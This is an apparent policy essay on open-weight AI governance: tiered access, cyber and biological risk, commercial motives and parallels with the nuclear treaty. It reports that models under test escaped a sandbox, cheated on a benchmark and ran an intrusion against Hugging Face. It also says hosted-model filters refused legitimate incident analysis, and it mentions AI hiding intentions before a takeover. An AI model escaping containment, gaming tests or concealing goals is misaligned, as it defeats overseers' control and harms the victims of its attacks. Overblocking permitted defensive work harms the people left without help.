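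*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but criticises its accountability: who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what someone can do if they are refused. Some security researchers didn't understand what kind of access they had. Independent testers face similar uncertainty because the EU's code of practice asks developers to give them "appropriate access" without defining the term.

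RUSI also contrasts two ways for governments to get access. The EU's AI Office can demand it under a published law, whereas the American reviews depend on a classified threshold. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but not the rules for admitting defenders, because an applicant who doesn't know why they failed can't correct a mistake.

### The case for giving defenders open models

By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first published on 24 July. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban and warn against premature restrictions.

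Advocates of open models argue mainly that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find faults and develop safeguards when they can examine a model themselves.

The June order supports the argument about single points of failure, since one letter from the commerce secretary left every customer without two leading models. The argument about outside scrutiny is weaker. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, but people who run Linux install security fixes to protect themselves, while an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a better safeguard.

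An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had just illustrated the argument about defenders' needs. The company discovered the intruder in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. An AI agent system ran the whole attack. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

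The company's staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Investigating an attack means submitting real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it inside the company.

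Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had "refused a large part of that work" as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and the attackers as OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, the OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and were trying to cheat on a benchmark. The attack therefore came from closed models that their own developer was testing, while an open model helped with the defence.

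This is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence against tiers. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Where filters can't recognise a defender, a vetting programme could solve the problem if the defender joins before the emergency. The stricter filters that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 about two weeks earlier may also have worsened the obstruction.

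GLM-5.2 was also months behind the best closed models. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work more than it needed the most capable one, so a rule restricting only models stronger than GLM-5.2 would not have hurt it. But it also needed weights it could run itself, because vetted access to a hosted model would not have kept the credentials inside the company. It advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready in advance.

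David Sacks concluded more broadly that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, similarly asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Open models lag only briefly in hacking, which suggests that such a restriction controls that capability for a few months at most.

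### Commercial interests

Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model people want to run. Three days after the letter appeared, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can charge customers to run models that someone else gives away.

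Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Cheap open models could force them to lower their prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

The accusation only partly fits the companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though most of their models are closed. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei opposes a ban too. He acknowledged that barring American businesses from using these models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that such protection had never been his goal. He does support tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and both would slow some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals.

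The signatories also have an interest in distillation. Their letter defends it as a widely used and legitimate technique, which suits companies that want to improve their models with other models' outputs. AI companies can benefit from vetting as well, because being named a trusted partner of the US government can help them win contracts. RUSI points out that this gives them a reason to offer the government early access even when they dislike the terms.

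### Attack and defence in hacking and biology

According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Amodei replied to the letter within three days. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he rejected the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his example. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, showed.

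The signatories don't answer this point. When they explain why defenders need capable models, they discuss only cybersecurity.

Amodei presents the danger as a worry to investigate, and wants Anthropic's proposed safety tests to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how long a country would take to make and distribute a vaccine. Someone would have to estimate that separately before deciding whether attackers or defenders gain more.

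The evidence about hacking is much better because attacks happen every day. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, and he expected attacks to grow as a result. An attacker can let an AI agent try a thousand things and lose nothing if most of them fail, but a company that lets an agent reconfigure its network could shut down its own operations.

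Defenders were also making progress. The NCSC's chief executive said in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn, and that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated tools, designed for testing a company's own security, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent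 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This gives little support to either side of the argument about open weights. Open models did help the attackers, which the letter's signatories should count as a drawback, but criminals also get access to closed models through the illegal resellers. If good practice would have stopped nearly all these attacks, most victims needed staff and time for basic repairs more than they needed a better model.

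The finding may not hold for long. A week later the agency published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models completed the hardest practice network the UK AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the testers had not planted a flaw in the network for the models to find. The autumn attackers used cheap models on old weaknesses, but models like these two may be able to find new weaknesses.

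Even so, defenders against hacking have advantages besides quicker repairs. Frequent attacks show them where they are weak, and victims can often restore their data from backups. A biological attack would be rare, and nobody could reverse the deaths.

The letter's argument is therefore strong for most security work but weak for the most dangerous biology. But Amodei's fear is a forecast, and an attack may take longer than he expects because laboratory work requires practical skill.

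### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander thinks open weights probably won't last, but he would not spend effort on banning them now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so people who demand restrictions early will use up their influence and lose. He thinks they should demand early action only when acting after the first visible harm would be too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI as one such case, because the system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

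He thinks criminal hacking is different. Open models might cause billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He extends the argument to bioterrorism with some hesitation. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a small attack at that earlier stage to cause a panic and a ban.

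The weak point, which he concedes, is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Going from twice to about a thousand times as effective takes nine more doublings. Suppose effectiveness doubled every two months, so that the warning period lasted a year and a half, and that someone made a serious attempt once every five years on average. If the attempts were independent,

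chance of no warning = e^(−1.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.74.

Both rates are invented, but on these figures the chance of no warning would be about three in four. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts became five times as common, the chance of no warning would fall to e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. That is much lower, but still too high to rely on getting a warning when the result could be a pandemic.

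He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments enough, but a gradual increase in familiar crimes may never cause the panic he predicts. When attacks rose markedly in the autumn of 2026, the NCSC responded by urging organisations to take ordinary precautions.

Waiting has another drawback for open weights, because a ban after a disaster would not recall the model that the attacker used. Waiting is reasonable for harms that society can absorb while it learns, which include most hacking, but for biological weapons it relies on a warning that may not come.

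### Countries with and without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides countries into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it as fully as possible. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

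Many countries think the five have not kept their side of the bargain, since they all still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later. India never joined the treaty. In 1998, the year India tested several bombs, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined. The older treaty's defenders can reply that a country without the bomb is also safer if its neighbours don't have it either.

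Countries that depend on foreign AI now make a similar complaint about hierarchy. RUSI argues that the June order, which cut off foreign users, showed allies that they could lose a leading model overnight. Z.ai, a competitor, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Another competitor, the Japanese company Sakana, promoted a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, announced plans for a national model.

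Countries excluded from the best AI models are in some ways worse off than countries barred from nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has public criteria and promises those countries something in return, whereas the American threshold for reviewing AI models is secret, and no treaty gives foreign defenders a right to the results. A country does not need a bomb to run its power stations safely, but it may struggle to protect them from hackers without the best AI models. However, the treaty's two classes are permanent, while a country excluded from a closed model can usually download a similar one within months.

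That second chance currently depends on China. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), policy specialist Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones, at least on the margin. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks foreign open models are significantly better for middle-sized powers than foreign closed ones, but warns that they may still create dependence. Lawfare compares them to the cheap Chinese telephone networks that poorer countries bought twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

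The comparison with telephone networks is fair for countries that also rent Chinese computing and support. It is less fair for a country that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, because nobody can switch that copy off, though the country can still lose access to the next version.

In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese version of tiered openness, in which developers would release basic models freely, officials would review leading ones, and the most sensitive would stay inside China.

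In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use a model over the internet. A CNAS commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, described the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open models. But days later, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process that let them keep releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

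The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of American practice. American export law exempts published weights, and the June order tried to stop foreigners from using hosted models. China would let foreigners use hosted models but would control the transfer of the models themselves. If both governments tightened their rules, a country with no leading developer of its own could rent Chinese models, which Beijing could cut off, but might struggle to get its own copy of a recent model.

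Governments that want other countries to respect their restrictions will probably have to offer something in return, as the nuclear powers did in 1968. For hacking models, they could start by giving foreign hospitals, banks and power companies early access. The loss of secrecy would matter little, because these models keep their advantage for only months. For biology, a better offer might be vaccines and disease monitoring, which protect a country without giving it the dangerous model.
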